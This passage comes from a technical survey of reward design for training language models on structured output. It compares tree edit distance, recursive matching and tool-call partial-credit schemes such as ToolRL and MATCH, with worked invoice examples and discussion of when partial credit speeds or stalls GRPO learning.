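A further rule keeps nested objects together. Suppose a file describes two customers, each with a long address and a long order history, and the model attaches each history to the wrong customer. Without the rule, a program could delete the nodes that hold each record together and insert new ones that regroup the pieces correctly. Hütter and colleagues count 8 edits in a schematic example of this kind, however large the pieces are. With the rule, the program has to delete the misplaced pieces and insert them again, which takes 400 edits if each piece has 100 nodes. This count seems to reflect the seriousness of the mistake better. The rule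 also makes the calculation feasible, because Hütter and colleagues prove that without it the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

JEDI's algorithm compares deleting, inserting and matching at each pair of nodes, much like the recursion above. When it matches two arrays, it aligns their children in order. Otherwise it finds the one-to-one pairing of the children with the smallest total distance, as recursive matching does for lists. Finding this pairing is the slow part, but the algorithm can often skip it. The distance between two subtrees is at least the difference in their sizes, so the algorithm can quickly calculate a lower bound on the pairing's total distance. If deletion or insertion gives a distance below that bound, the algorithm skips the pairing. In Hütter and colleagues' experiments, this made the algorithm up to ten times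 faster.

*Tree edit distance for hierarchical data compatible with HMIL paradigm* (Šopík and Strenáčik, 2022) proposes a distance that compares objects and arrays much as recursive matching does, ignoring the order of items. It puts keys on the branches and allows only leaves and whole subtrees to be deleted or inserted. An inner node can't be deleted while its children are kept, so this distance would penalize the extra "invoice" wrapper as heavily as recursive matching does.

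### The invoice again

If every object, array, key and value is a node, the gold invoice has 17 nodes and the model's has 22. Ignoring item order, turning the gold invoice into the model's requires changing the date, changing 10 bolts to 12, and inserting the line for screws. Each change is one edit and the line takes five insertions (an object, two keys and two values), so the distance is 7.

If order counts, the nuts lines and the bolts lines can't both be matched. The shortest edit sequence inserts the model's line for nuts (5 edits), changes the number of bolts from 10 to 12 (1 edit), and turns the gold line for nuts into one for screws by changing both values (2 edits). The date adds 1 more, for a total of 9 edits.

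| Method, with every edit costing 1 | Edits | Larger tree | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys as nodes, item order ignored | 7 | 22 | 0.68 |
| Keys as nodes, item order counts (JEDI) | 9 | 22 | 0.59 |
| Keys on branches, item order ignored | 5 | 13 | 0.62 |

The same invoice scored 0.50 under recursive matching with the union of leaves as the denominator. Edit distance gives a higher score because correct keys and brackets also earn credit. The model got 4 of its 8 values right, and 11 of its 14 other nodes match the gold invoice, so the score is 15/22, or 0.68.

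An invoice with the right structure but no correct values would score 11/17, or 0.65, only slightly below the model's invoice. With *LIFT*'s denominator, it would score 0.824, above the model's 0.821. Neither result seems right for accounting purposes, since the model's invoice at least has the correct vendor.

Credit for structure matters less in GRPO than you would expect from these figures. If all the attempts in a group have the right keys and the right number of items, each wrong value lowers the edit similarity by 1/17 and the leaf score by 1/6. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, so the two scores produce practically the same advantages. The choice between them matters only when the attempts differ in structure.

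### Edit distance as a reward

Some training methods use TEDS itself as a reward. *Can GRPO Boost Complex Multimodal Table Understanding?* (2025) uses it in a stage that teaches a model to recognize table structure. A later stage trains the model to answer questions about tables and scores each answer as either right or wrong.

Song, Eschbach-Dymanus and colleagues (2025) ran a fuller set of experiments in *Structured Document Translation via Format Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, FormatRL, trains a model to translate software manuals between English and Japanese or Chinese while keeping the XML markup intact. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 real documents and up to 400 synthetic ones, then used GRPO with eight attempts per document. The reward, TreeSim, compares XML structure using the same formula as TEDS. A document that can't be parsed gets −0.1.

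Training with TreeSim raised the share of test documents with exactly the right XML structure by an average of 3.69 percentage points over fine-tuning alone across four translation directions, or about seven more of the 190 documents per direction. Text quality barely changed, with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rising by an average of 0.22 points. The fine-tuned model already averaged nearly 98 out of 100 on TreeSim, so these experiments provide little evidence about a model that gets most of the structure wrong.

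Song and colleagues also tried other rewards, including Node-chrF, which walks through the two XML trees in parallel and compares the text of nodes in corresponding positions. Training on TreeSim produced the highest TreeSim scores in all four translation directions, and training on Node-chrF produced the highest Node-chrF scores in three. From English to Japanese, training on Node-chrF slightly lowered the Node-chrF score, from 59.77 to 59.26. Rewarding only valid XML did worst, which makes sense because that reward ignores the correct answer. Song and colleagues conclude that it harmed both structure and translation.

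The comparison with an all-or-nothing reward for exactly matching structure is less clear. Across eight training runs, the all-or-nothing reward improved exact matches most, followed by TreeSim, but in the detailed results TreeSim produced more exact matches in three of the four directions. Partial credit was therefore competitive even on exact matches, though the evidence doesn't show that it was better.

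Song and colleagues designed their evaluation metric, StrucAUC, so that a small structural error wouldn't sharply lower a document's score. One extra node can make Node-chrF compare every later node with the wrong partner, so StrucAUC calculates the score a second time after finding the best pairing of nodes. It then varies the number of structural edits allowed from 0 to 5. A document gets the second score if the edits it needs are within the limit, and the original score otherwise. StrucAUC is the area under the resulting curve. In their example, a document scores 16.89 as it stands and 52.92 after 3.5 edits (a wrong tag counts as half an edit). By their formula, its StrucAUC would be about 29.5.

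*SignReasoner* (Wang, Lin and Zhao, 2026) uses edit distance to train vision-language models to describe complicated traffic signs as nested dictionaries. The reward ignores order for most parts of a sign but requires lanes to be listed from left to right. The whole reward is 0 unless the model writes a caption before the dictionary and the dictionary can be parsed.

Wang and colleagues compute the score from the edit distance with a function that falls steeply at first and then levels off, so the first few edits lower the score more than later ones. They don't divide the distance by the size of the tree, so two errors lower the score as much on a sign with six lanes as on a sign with one.

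Reinforcement learning added little in these experiments. On a test of 195 signs, a model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 83.08% to 84.10%, a gain of two signs, and one based on Pangu-MM-7B rose from 83.59% to 84.10%, a gain of one. Nearly all of the improvement over the original models came from the earlier fine-tuning. In the ablation with Qwen, the parse check alone gave 83.08%, adding edit distance raised this to 83.96%, and the full product reached 84.10%. This order is consistent with edit distance helping, but the test is so small that the differences could easily be due to chance.

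### When edit distance and recursive matching disagree

The two methods can rank outputs differently when one output leaves something out and another gets values wrong. Here are two invented attempts at the Acme invoice, with item order ignored:

| Attempt | Edits | Edit similarity | Leaf score (union) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the line for nuts, otherwise correct | 5 | 12/17 = 0.71 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
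| Has both lines, but the date and both quantities are wrong | 3 | 14/17 = 0.82 | 3/6 = 0.50 |

Recursive matching scores the attempt with the missing line above the one with three wrong values, and edit distance reverses that order. An object with $k$ single values has $2k+1$ nodes, so a missing object adds $2k+1$ edits to the distance, while one with every value wrong adds only $k$. The union of leaves counts $k$ errors in both cases. If the model can't read a line, edit distance therefore rewards it more for inventing one with the right keys than for leaving it out. This is a poor incentive for invoices, but it may be acceptable if a person will correct the output by hand and would rather overwrite three values than type in a missing line.

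Edit distance gives more credit than recursive matching when the model puts correct content in slightly the wrong structure. The perfect invoice inside an extra wrapper scores 17/19, or 0.89. Writing "supplier" instead of "vendor" lowers the similarity of the model's original invoice only from 0.68 to 0.64, a much smaller loss than under recursive matching.

Another of Song and colleagues' rewards resembles recursive matching, since it pairs the nodes of the two documents with the Hungarian algorithm and scores their text. This allows a rough comparison with TreeSim in training. TreeSim led to more exact structural matches in three directions and tied in the fourth, while the matching reward led to slightly higher BLEU scores in three. But TreeSim scores structure and the matching reward mostly scores text, so the differences may come more from what the rewards measure than from how they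 align the trees.

Edit distance is probably the better choice when getting the structure right is part of the task, as in translating marked-up documents or reconstructing tables. Recursive matching suits extraction into a fixed schema, where the keys are known in advance and the user needs the values. If constrained decoding already guarantees the keys, there is little point in rewarding them.

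## Turning a match score into a training reward

Recursive matching and tree edit distance both compare two trees, but a model in training also produces text that no parser can turn into a tree. Before using either score as a reward, a developer has to decide which outputs get no reward, how much to reward correct form relative to correct content, and whether to give any credit for a value when the object or tool it belongs to is wrong. Researchers have made these choices in quite different ways and have rarely tested them one at a time.

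### Which outputs earn nothing

A gate sets some or all of the reward to zero unless the output meets a condition. The most common condition is that the output is parseable. Agarwal, Joshi and Rojkova (2025), in *Think Inside the JSON*, trained a small model to turn unstructured text, such as production records, into JSON. Their content reward is 0 if the answer is missing or unparseable. In training, Stockmark's document parser also earns zero for unparseable output and a graded score for everything else.

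A parse gate gives 0 to output that the next program can't parse, but it can also penalize correct content. Suppose one attempt at the Acme invoice is perfect except for a trailing comma, and another is valid but has only the vendor right. The first gets 0 and the second gets a small positive score. GRPO then makes every token of the first attempt less likely, including the correct date and quantities, because all the tokens in an attempt share one advantage.

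A parseable invoice with every leaf wrong has a match score of 0. If unparseable output also gets a reward of 0, training can't favour the invoice over gibberish. Song and colleagues avoided this tie in their work on XML translation by giving unparseable documents a reward of −0.1.

In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two Llama models to write JSON that conforms to complicated schemas. Their validator calculates the share of tokens in the output that are correct, even if the output doesn't parse. If a missing comma or bracket stops the parser, the validator splits the text at the error, pads it with control characters and checks the rest. Before training, 23% of the smaller model's outputs on a sample of the tasks failed to parse, and a parse gate would have given them no credit.

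This reward measures agreement with a schema, and most of the output has no gold object to compare against. If the schema requires only a string for the vendor and a whole number for the quantity, an invoice with the wrong vendor and quantity can still earn the full reward. Some tasks also check particular values, such as a string the model must encode or escape correctly. Dividing by the length of the output means that extra correct tokens dilute a mistake. Ten wrong tokens lower the reward by 0.10 in an output of 100 tokens and by 0.05 in an output of 200.

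Lu and colleagues trained on about 37,000 schemas and tested on 3,746 others:

| Model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 36.45% | 60.59% | 79.67% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 28.51% | 56.48% | 72.50% |

These are large gains, but the two kinds of training used different data, partly because valid examples for the complicated schemas were hard to obtain. The reinforcement learning also added a second, learned reward. The table therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from partial credit.

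In an ablation on the 3B model, training with a right-or-wrong verifier gave a score of 31.15% after 10,000 samples, and adding the fine-grained validator raised it to 35.59%. Having the model write comments about the structure as it generated the JSON raised the score much more, to 44.89%. Partial credit seems to have helped, but the ablation gives only one score for each setting and covers a short training run.

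The benefit didn't carry over consistently to other tasks. On the live portion of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a public test of tool calls, the 8B model scored 70.10% after reinforcement learning and 52.69% after supervised fine-tuning. The 3B model scored lower after reinforcement learning (57.00%) than after supervised fine-tuning (64.10%).

### How much form earns

Suppose a reward gives weight $w$ to form, scored as 0 or 1, and weight $1-w$ to content. A well-formed output with content score $a$ outranks a malformed one with content score $b$ whenever

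$$b-a<\frac{w}{1-w}$$

With $w=0.3$, the right-hand side is about 0.43. A well-formed invoice with half its content right would score higher than a malformed one with 90% right, but lower than a malformed one with all of it right. Once $w$ exceeds 0.5, a well-formed output always scores higher than a malformed one. This calculation assumes the program can still score the content of a malformed output, as it could if the only fault were a missing tag around readable JSON.

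Like the credit for structure in edit distance, $w$ has almost no effect unless some attempts in a GRPO group are malformed, which is most likely early in training.

In Agarwal and colleagues' design, half of the content reward depends only on size:

$$r=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{top-level fields with equal values}}{\text{top-level fields in either object}}+\frac{\min(\ell_a,\ell_g)}{\max(\ell_a,\ell_g)}\right)$$

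Here $\ell_a$ and $\ell_g$ are the lengths of the model's object and the gold object. The algorithm measures them after parsing, and in Python the length of a parsed object is its number of top-level keys. On that reading, the length term for the Acme invoice is 1, because both objects have three keys. Only one of the three fields, the vendor, has the same value in both, so the reward is 0.67, which the algorithm rounds to 0.7. An invoice with the right keys and no correct values would earn 0.5, and an empty object would earn 0.2.

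This calculation treats the list of items as a single field, so one wrong leaf makes the whole list count as wrong. Correcting the quantity of bolts would not raise the reward, even if the screws were also removed, because the nuts would still come first and an ordinary equality test on lists depends on order. This could be a serious limitation for Agarwal and colleagues' data, since their objects store much of their content in nested arrays.

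Rounding hides some of the remaining differences. In an object with $n$ top-level fields, correcting one field adds $1/(2n)$, which is less than 0.1 when $n > 5$, so the rounded reward may not change. Agarwal and colleagues define an attempt's advantage as the share of other attempts in the group with a lower reward, so two attempts whose rewards round to the same number have the same advantage even if one is better.

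Agarwal and colleagues used the reward to train a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on 20,000 examples, along with a separate reward for putting the reasoning and answer in the right tags. They then fine-tuned the model on 10,000 worked examples. In a test on 6,500 texts, it matched 62.41% of fields on average, compared with 42.88% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 41.43% for the much larger DeepSeek R1. The other models hadn't had this training, and the researchers didn't compare different rewards, so the result is better evidence for the whole training procedure than for the reward itself.

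*RL-Struct* gives form even more weight. Its reward adds five terms:

$$R=R_{\text{valid}}+R_{\text{struct}}+0.5R_{\text{format}}+0.5R_{\text{correct}}+0.1R_{\text{length}}$$

The validity term is 1 if a parser can read the output, and the structure term is 1 if all the required keys appear. The format term gives up to 0.8 for putting the output in a labelled code block. The correctness term is an F1 score for the content, and the length term is −0.1 if the output is too short or too long. By these formulas, the highest possible reward is 2.9, and only 0.5 of that comes from content.

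A well-formatted object with every required key but worthless content therefore earns 2.4, while one with perfect content and a stray comma that makes it unparseable earns at most 1.9. The unparseable object keeps its credit for keys and formatting, so there is no gate, but the weights rank outputs much as a gate would. In training, validity rose during the first 100 steps and content improved more gradually over the next 150. *RL-Struct* attributes this order to the weights and the use of GRPO, though syntax may be easier to learn.

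The experiments used Qwen3-4B to generate recipes in JSON, with results averaged over three runs. Valid outputs rose from 72.1% after supervised fine-tuning to 92.1% after reinforcement learning, and a composite measure of content accuracy rose from 80.0% to 84.5%. Constrained decoding reached 100% validity with a content accuracy of 79.5%, but ran at about a sixth of the speed. The model can learn the format well, but a developer who can accept slower output doesn't need training to get valid JSON.

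Removing a single term from the reward mostly affected what that term measured. Without the validity term, valid outputs fell to 68.3%. Without the structure term, 90.5% of outputs were still valid, but structural accuracy fell from 89.7% to 45.6% because the objects lacked required keys. Learning to write valid JSON evidently didn't teach the model which keys to include. *RL-Struct* tested neither an all-or-nothing reward nor a version without the content term, so its experiments don't isolate the effect of partial credit for content.

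Cao, Zhan and colleagues (2026) similarly rewarded both form and content in *Agents-K1*. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to extract entities and relations from scientific papers, with a reward covering format, JSON validity and a task-specific F1 score. The trained model outperformed an open 8-billion-parameter model across ten benchmarks and matched a 32-billion-parameter base model at named entity recognition. This suggests that a small model can learn extraction well with such a reward, but a comparison with other models can't separate the effect of the F1 score from that of the data and the rest of the training.

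### Partial credit for tool calls

Tool calls provide better evidence, because researchers have trained the same models on the same data with different rewards. A tool call is a small tree with the tool's name at the top and named parameters below it, each with a value. The correct call is often known exactly, so a program can check every part.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, score calls by adding three amounts. The tool names earn their Jaccard index (shared names divided by distinct names). For each correct call, the parameter names earn another Jaccard index, and each correct value earns 1. The program pairs the predicted calls with the correct ones to make the total as large as possible, then rescales it:

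$$R_{\text{correct}}=6\cdot\frac{R_{\max}}{S_{\max}}-3$$

$R_{\max}$ is the total for the best pairing and $S_{\max}$ is the total for a perfect answer. The result runs from −3 to 3. The model earns another point if its thoughts, tool calls and reply appear between the required markers and in the right order.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to pay Acme Ltd 450 pounds on 1 April, and the correct call is schedule_payment with a vendor, an amount and a date. A perfect answer earns 1 for the tool name, 1 for the parameter names and 3 for the values, so $S_{\max}$ is 5. If the model gets only the amount wrong, the total is 4 and the reward is $6\times4/5-3$, or 1.8. An all-or-nothing reward would give this call the same score as a call to an unrelated tool with invented arguments.

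Qian and colleagues trained on 4,000 examples from three public datasets, with four attempts per prompt. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 58.38% on BFCL, compared with 41.97% before training and 36.53% after supervised fine-tuning on the same examples. Llama-3.2-3B scored 44.10%, no better than the 44.16% it reached with supervised fine-tuning. These figures compare training methods, so they don't measure the effect of partial credit.

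For that, Qian and colleagues made the correctness reward progressively coarser while leaving the rest of the training alone. One version requires exact sets of tool names and parameter names but still credits each value separately. A coarser one gives credit for a call's parameters only if they are all correct, and the coarsest gives credit only if the whole set of calls is correct. The overall BFCL scores were:

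| Correctness reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit for each part | 46.20% | 52.98% | 44.10% |
| Exact names, credit for each value | 40.71% | 52.06% | 39.82% |
| All parameters or none | 37.65% | 51.36% | 38.62% |
| Whole answer or nothing | 36.72% | 51.40% | 35.95% |

The most fine-grained reward did best for all three models. The gap between partial credit and all-or-nothing is only 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B, but 8 or 9 points for the other two.

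Judging by the category scores, partial credit seems to have helped these two models in different ways. As the reward became coarser, Llama's accuracy on one set of ordinary calls fell from 74.38% to 52.00%, as one would expect if partial credit taught the model to construct calls. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the same calls barely changed, from 77.96% to 76.44%. Most of its decline was in recognizing when none of the available tools was suitable, where its score fell from 56.44% to 12.24%. It isn't clear why credit for parts of a call would help a model refrain from calling a tool, so the cause may be something else about those training runs.

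The comparison also depends on rescaling $S_{\max}$ to 1 for the coarsest reward. If it stayed at 5 in the payment example, a perfect call would score only 1.2 points more than a useless one, and the formatting point would count almost as much. The table would then partly reflect a change in the weight of formatting.

GRPO's rescaling cancels out the reward's overall range but preserves the ratio between its parts, with correctness spanning six points and formatting spanning one. In a separate experiment, Qian and colleagues reduced the weight on correctness by narrowing its range to between −1 and 1. The overall score fell from 46.20% to 39.47% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 52.98% to 51.76% for Qwen2.5-3B, and from 44.10% to 42.47% for Llama-3.2-3B. Most of the drop for Qwen2.5-1.5B was again in recognizing unsuitable tools.

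They also tried changing the weights during training. Moving gradually from equal weights to weighting correctness three times as heavily as formatting gave scores of 45.71%, 53.81% and 46.85%, so two of the three models improved on the fixed weights. An abrupt change after 30 steps did worse than the fixed weights for all three. Qian and colleagues conclude that smooth transitions are better, but the choice of weights could also explain the results, because the abrupt schedule ended by weighting correctness twelve times as heavily as formatting.

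### Correct arguments for the wrong tool

Partial credit can reward the details of a call that does the wrong thing. Suppose the assistant calls cancel_payment instead of schedule_payment but gives the correct vendor, amount and date. Under the formulas in *ToolRL*, the call loses only the point for the tool name and earns 1.8, the same as a call to schedule_payment with one wrong value. To avoid this, *MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) rewards arguments only when the tool name is correct.

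Their method, also called MATCH, gives a call 0.4 for the correct tool name. It adds 0.3 if the parameter names are exactly right, and another 0.3 if the values are all right too. Any call to the wrong tool earns 0. For an answer with several calls, the program goes through the correct calls in order, pairs each with the best unused prediction for the same tool, and averages the scores. A small additional term rewards the required tags. The payment example gives:

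| Attempt | ToolRL (−3 to 3) | MATCH (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct call | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| Right tool, one wrong value | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Right tool, three wrong values | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| Right tool, date missing | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Wrong tool, correct arguments | 1.8 | 0 |

MATCH ranks the cancelled payment last, which seems right for a call that would do the opposite of what the user asked. But it is less precise about values, since one wrong value earns the same reward as three. It also gives a missing date less reward than three wrong values, so inventing a date earns more than leaving it out.

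Neither reward penalizes extra calls much. MATCH ignores them. ToolRL compares sets of tool names, so an extra call to a different tool lowers the score but a second call to the same tool doesn't. A model that paid Acme correctly and then scheduled another payment to the wrong company would get full marks for correctness under both sets of formulas. Counting extra calls in the denominator, as ANLS\* does with extra list items, would lower that model's score.

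Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same 4,000 examples as Qian and colleagues, restricting the updates to examples that require a tool call. MATCH also includes a curriculum, which concentrates each round of training on prompts near the model's current average difficulty and adds some harder ones. They tested each reward with and without it, on BFCL and on API-Bank, a test of tool use in conversations:

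| Reward | API-Bank, all data | API-Bank, curriculum | BFCL, all data | BFCL, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 60.47% | 64.82% | 53.91% | 57.38% |
| ToolRL | 64.32% | 65.33% | 57.73% | 60.05% |
| MATCH | 66.67% | 72.19% | 59.62% | 62.87% |

ToolRL's reward beat the all-or-nothing reward in all four columns, and MATCH's reward beat both. The curriculum uses the rewards to estimate difficulty, so changing the reward also changes which prompts the model trains on. The columns without the curriculum therefore give a cleaner comparison, and in them ToolRL-style partial credit added nearly 4 points on each test. This extends Qian and colleagues' finding to a larger model. Their result for ToolRL on Qwen2.5-7B was within a point of the one here.

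Without the curriculum, MATCH's reward has a smaller advantage over ToolRL's, at 2.35 points on API-Bank and 1.89 on BFCL. The API-Bank percentages imply a test of 597 questions, so 2.35 points is 14 questions and could easily be due to chance. Even if the advantage is real, the gate may not be the cause, because the two rewards also differ in how they score parameter names and values, how they pair calls, and how much weight they give to formatting. A direct test of the gate would keep ToolRL's scores for names and values but give no credit for arguments when the tool is wrong.

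With the curriculum on, Liu and colleagues tried seven ways of dividing the reward among tool name, parameter names and parameter values, and API-Bank scores ranged from 69.32% to 72.50%. The exact weights therefore seem to matter less than having all three parts. Changing only the initial difficulty estimates had a larger effect. The score was 72.19% when the estimates came from the model's own attempts, 68.17% when every prompt started at the same difficulty, and 65.83% when the starting difficulties were random.

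Rewarding only the tool name produced a score of 64.15% on API-Bank, almost as high as the all-or-nothing reward's 64.82%, possibly because the model could already fill in many arguments correctly once it had chosen the right tool. Adding credit for parameter names raised the score to 69.51%, and also adding credit for values raised it to 72.19%.

The gains also differed between models. On API-Bank, the complete MATCH system, including the curriculum, beat the published ToolRL results by 0.67 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B, 1.17 with Qwen2.5-3B, 6.53 with Llama-3.2-3B and 7.53 with Qwen2.5-7B. The gains for the two smaller Qwen models amount to four and seven questions.

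A gate on the tool name can also remove a useful signal. If all four attempts at a prompt call the wrong tool, they get 0 for the call, and GRPO can't distinguish the one that read the vendor and amount correctly. ToolRL's reward would score that attempt higher, which might teach the model to extract arguments but would also make a call to the wrong tool more likely. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how often the model chooses the right tool to begin with.

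The same choice arises in the invoice, where recursive matching gives "washer, 10" half credit against "bolt, 10". Gating the quantity on the name would remove that credit, which is sensible because 10 washers are no use to someone who ordered bolts. Gating the date on the vendor makes less sense, since the model can read either one correctly without the other. The gate also needs a tolerant comparison. If the model wrote "bolts" instead of "bolt", an exact gate would remove the credit for a correct quantity.

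## When partial credit speeds learning and when it stalls it

The usual argument for partial credit starts with groups in which every attempt fails. An all-or-nothing reward gives these attempts the same score, so the model learns nothing from them under GRPO, but partial scores usually differ between failed attempts. The argument then says that as the model's partial scores rise, it should also get whole objects right more often. The first part is mostly arithmetic, but the second is an assumption about the task and is sometimes false.

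### Ten leaves and eight attempts

Suppose a gold object has ten leaves, the model gets each one right independently with probability $q$, and the trainer samples eight attempts. Each attempt is perfect with probability $q^{10}$, so at least one of the eight is perfect with probability $1-(1-q^{10})^8$.

| Accuracy per leaf | Perfect attempts | Groups with a perfect attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
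| 70% | 2.8% | 20% |
| 80% | 10.7% | 60% |
| 90% | 34.9% | 97% |
| 99% | 90.4% | over 99.9% |

At 50% accuracy, more than 99% of groups provide no learning signal under an all-or-nothing reward, and the trainer would need about 710 attempts at a prompt for an even chance of one perfect object. At 90%, this problem almost disappears. At 99%, groups again start to provide no signal, because all eight attempts are perfect 45% of the time. Partial credit can't help with those groups, since a perfect object scores 1 under either reward.

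Partial scores distinguish failed attempts from one another. At 50% accuracy per leaf, the chance that all eight attempts have the same number of correct leaves is about 1 in 50,000. If the leaves are equally hard, raising the accuracy per leaf from 50% to 60% also makes a perfect object about six times as likely.

However, the leaves of a real object are rarely equally hard. Suppose the model always gets nine of them right and gets the tenth right 1% of the time. Its average accuracy is about 90%, but only 8% of groups contain a perfect object. Nearly every attempt already scores 0.9, and the model has nothing more to gain from the easy leaves. Errors can also occur together. If a blurred scan makes the model equally likely to get every leaf right or every leaf wrong, the average accuracy is only 50%, but more than 99% of groups contain a perfect object. A developer therefore can't tell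 from average accuracy alone whether an all-or-nothing reward will work.

### Why a model can settle for a mediocre answer

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show how credit for partly correct outputs can slow learning. They study policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. In their simplest model, each possible output $y$ has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. During training the logit changes at the rate

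$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathrm{logit}(y)=\pi(y)\,\bigl(r(y)-V\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability, $r(y)$ is its reward and $V$ is the average reward. A common output with a modest advantage can therefore gain faster than a rare output with a large one.

This invented example uses the rewards from one of Shang and colleagues' simulations. The correct output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%. A mediocre output has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%. Another 69 outputs each have a reward of −1 and a probability of 1%. The average reward is −0.44, so the correct output has an advantage of 1.44 and the mediocre one 1.24. Each output's logit grows at a rate equal to its advantage times its probability, which is 0.014 for the correct output and 0.372 for the mediocre one. The mediocre output's logit therefore grows 26 times as fast, and because the probabilities must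 add up to 1, the correct output at first becomes less likely. If the mediocre output had a reward of −1 like the other 69, only the correct output's logit would rise.

Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the correct output starts out rare enough. The model first moves nearly all its probability to the mediocre output. Almost everything it produces then earns the same reward, so the updates become tiny and the model takes a long time to move away from the mediocre output.

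The size of the delay is less clear. If $p$ is the initial probability of the correct output, the proof shows that learning takes at least on the order of $p^{-14/13}$ with credit for the mediocre output and at most on the order of $1/p$ without it. The exponents are so close that, ignoring constants, $p$ would have to shrink by a factor of about 8,000 for the ratio between the two bounds to double. The true ratio of learning times could be much larger, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that partial credit makes learning many times slower in ordinary cases.

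Partial credit carries this risk when an incorrect output scores above the current average and is much more common than the correct one. Training generally makes outputs that score below the average less likely despite their partial credit, and rewarding a very rare output has little effect.

The theorem also assumes a single prompt and exact gradients, which take every possible output into account, however rare. GRPO learns only from the outputs it samples, and an output with a one-in-a-thousand probability will usually not appear in eight attempts. The theorem therefore does not cover the silent groups that motivate partial credit, although Shang and colleagues report similar trends in simulations with sampled gradients.

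The theorem also assumes that the outputs have nothing in common, which fits structured output poorly. Two invoices that differ by one digit share almost all their tokens, so making one more likely probably makes the other more likely too. Shang and colleagues extend their analysis to outputs that share features, and find that credit for a mediocre output that resembles the correct one doesn't necessarily hinder learning. They also prove that, under certain conditions on the features, the model reaches the best average reward if this near miss gets partial credit, but never reaches it if the near miss gets the lowest reward. With the lowest reward, training makes the near miss less likely, which reduces the probability of the correct output even more.

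### An experiment with two constraints

To test the idea on a language model, Shang and colleagues added two instructions to each of a set of ordinary prompts, such as starting the response with a verb. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO on several such datasets, each with its own pair of instructions. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the response followed. The other gave 1 for following both and 0 otherwise.

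When the untrained model followed one of the two instructions much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it followed the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well.

It isn't clear why the model gets stuck, but the harm must occur while it is still learning the easy instruction. Once every attempt in a group follows that instruction, the rewards are 0.5 and 1 with partial credit and 0 and 1 without it. GRPO rescales both pairs to the same advantages, so from then on both reward schemes train the model in the same way.

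Suppose six of eight attempts follow only the easy instruction and two follow neither. An all-or-nothing reward gives no update. Partial credit gives the six an advantage of about 0.58 and the two −1.73, so the model learns to imitate six responses that all break the hard instruction. If one attempt follows both instructions, six follow only the easy one and one follows neither, partial credit gives the six an advantage of 0, while the all-or-nothing reward gives them −0.38 and pushes the model away from them. Many partial-credit updates like these could make the model follow the hard instruction less often. By the time every attempt follows the easy instruction and the two rewards give the same advantages, there may be too few successes left to learn from.

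However, Shang and colleagues also found cases in which the model initially followed one instruction far more often than the other and still learned both quickly with partial credit, even when the all-or-nothing reward failed.

Whether partial credit speeds or stalls learning depends on how often the model already produces fully correct outputs and on whether learning the easy parts makes the hard parts more or less likely. Partial credit is most likely to stall learning when fully correct outputs are much rarer than partly correct ones but still common enough for an all-or-nothing reward to reinforce. If fully correct outputs almost never appear, an all-or-nothing reward has almost nothing to reinforce. For that situation, Shang and colleagues cite work by Yiyou Sun and others, who got better results by starting with partial credit and later switching to all-or-nothing than by using all-or-nothing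 throughout. Partial credit does not always stall learning, and it beat all-or-nothing for all three models in Qian and colleagues' ablations on tool calls.

### Sharpening the reward as the model improves

A developer can also make that switch gradually. In *DocPO*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to transcribe text, tables and formulas from images. They were concerned that near-perfect transcriptions earn almost identical scores, leaving the model little to learn from on hard examples.

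Their reward for tables is a version of TEDS that puts more weight on structure. Inserting or deleting a node, or changing how many rows or columns a cell spans, adds 2 to the edit distance, while changing the content of a cell adds 1. For plain text, the reward is the string similarity from ANLS\*, without its threshold. A formula earns 0 unless it compiles. If it compiles, 80% of the reward depends on whether a small language model judges it equivalent to the correct formula, and 20% on edit distance.

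The trainer then raises each score $M$ to a power that grows during training:

$$r=M^{\gamma},\qquad \gamma=1+8\left(1-e^{-s/\tau}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the number of training steps so far and $\tau$ is about half the total. The exponent $\gamma$ starts at 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, then rises to about 6 halfway through training and 8 at the end. It grows somewhat faster when recent rewards vary a lot relative to their average.

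With an exponent of 8, scores of 0.95 and 0.98 become 0.66 and 0.85, so the gap between them widens from 0.03 to 0.19. A score of 0.5 becomes 0.004, so by the end of training a half-right transcription gets almost no reward, much as it would under an all-or-nothing scheme.

Wider gaps don't automatically mean stronger updates, because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group. The effect depends on how the scores are spread, as these two invented groups show:

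| Scores in the group | Advantages, exponent 1 | Advantages, exponent 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −1.31, −0.48, 0.41, 1.37 |
| 0.50, 0.90, 0.95, 1.00 | −1.70, 0.32, 0.57, 0.82 | −1.44, −0.26, 0.38, 1.31 |

When all four attempts are nearly perfect, the case that worried Wang and colleagues, the exponent makes hardly any difference. It matters more when the group includes a poor attempt. With the plain score, the poor attempt lowers the average, so GRPO reinforces all three of the others. With the exponent, GRPO discourages the attempt that scored 0.90 and puts most of the reinforcement on the perfect one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs about the curve don't guarantee larger advantages after rescaling.

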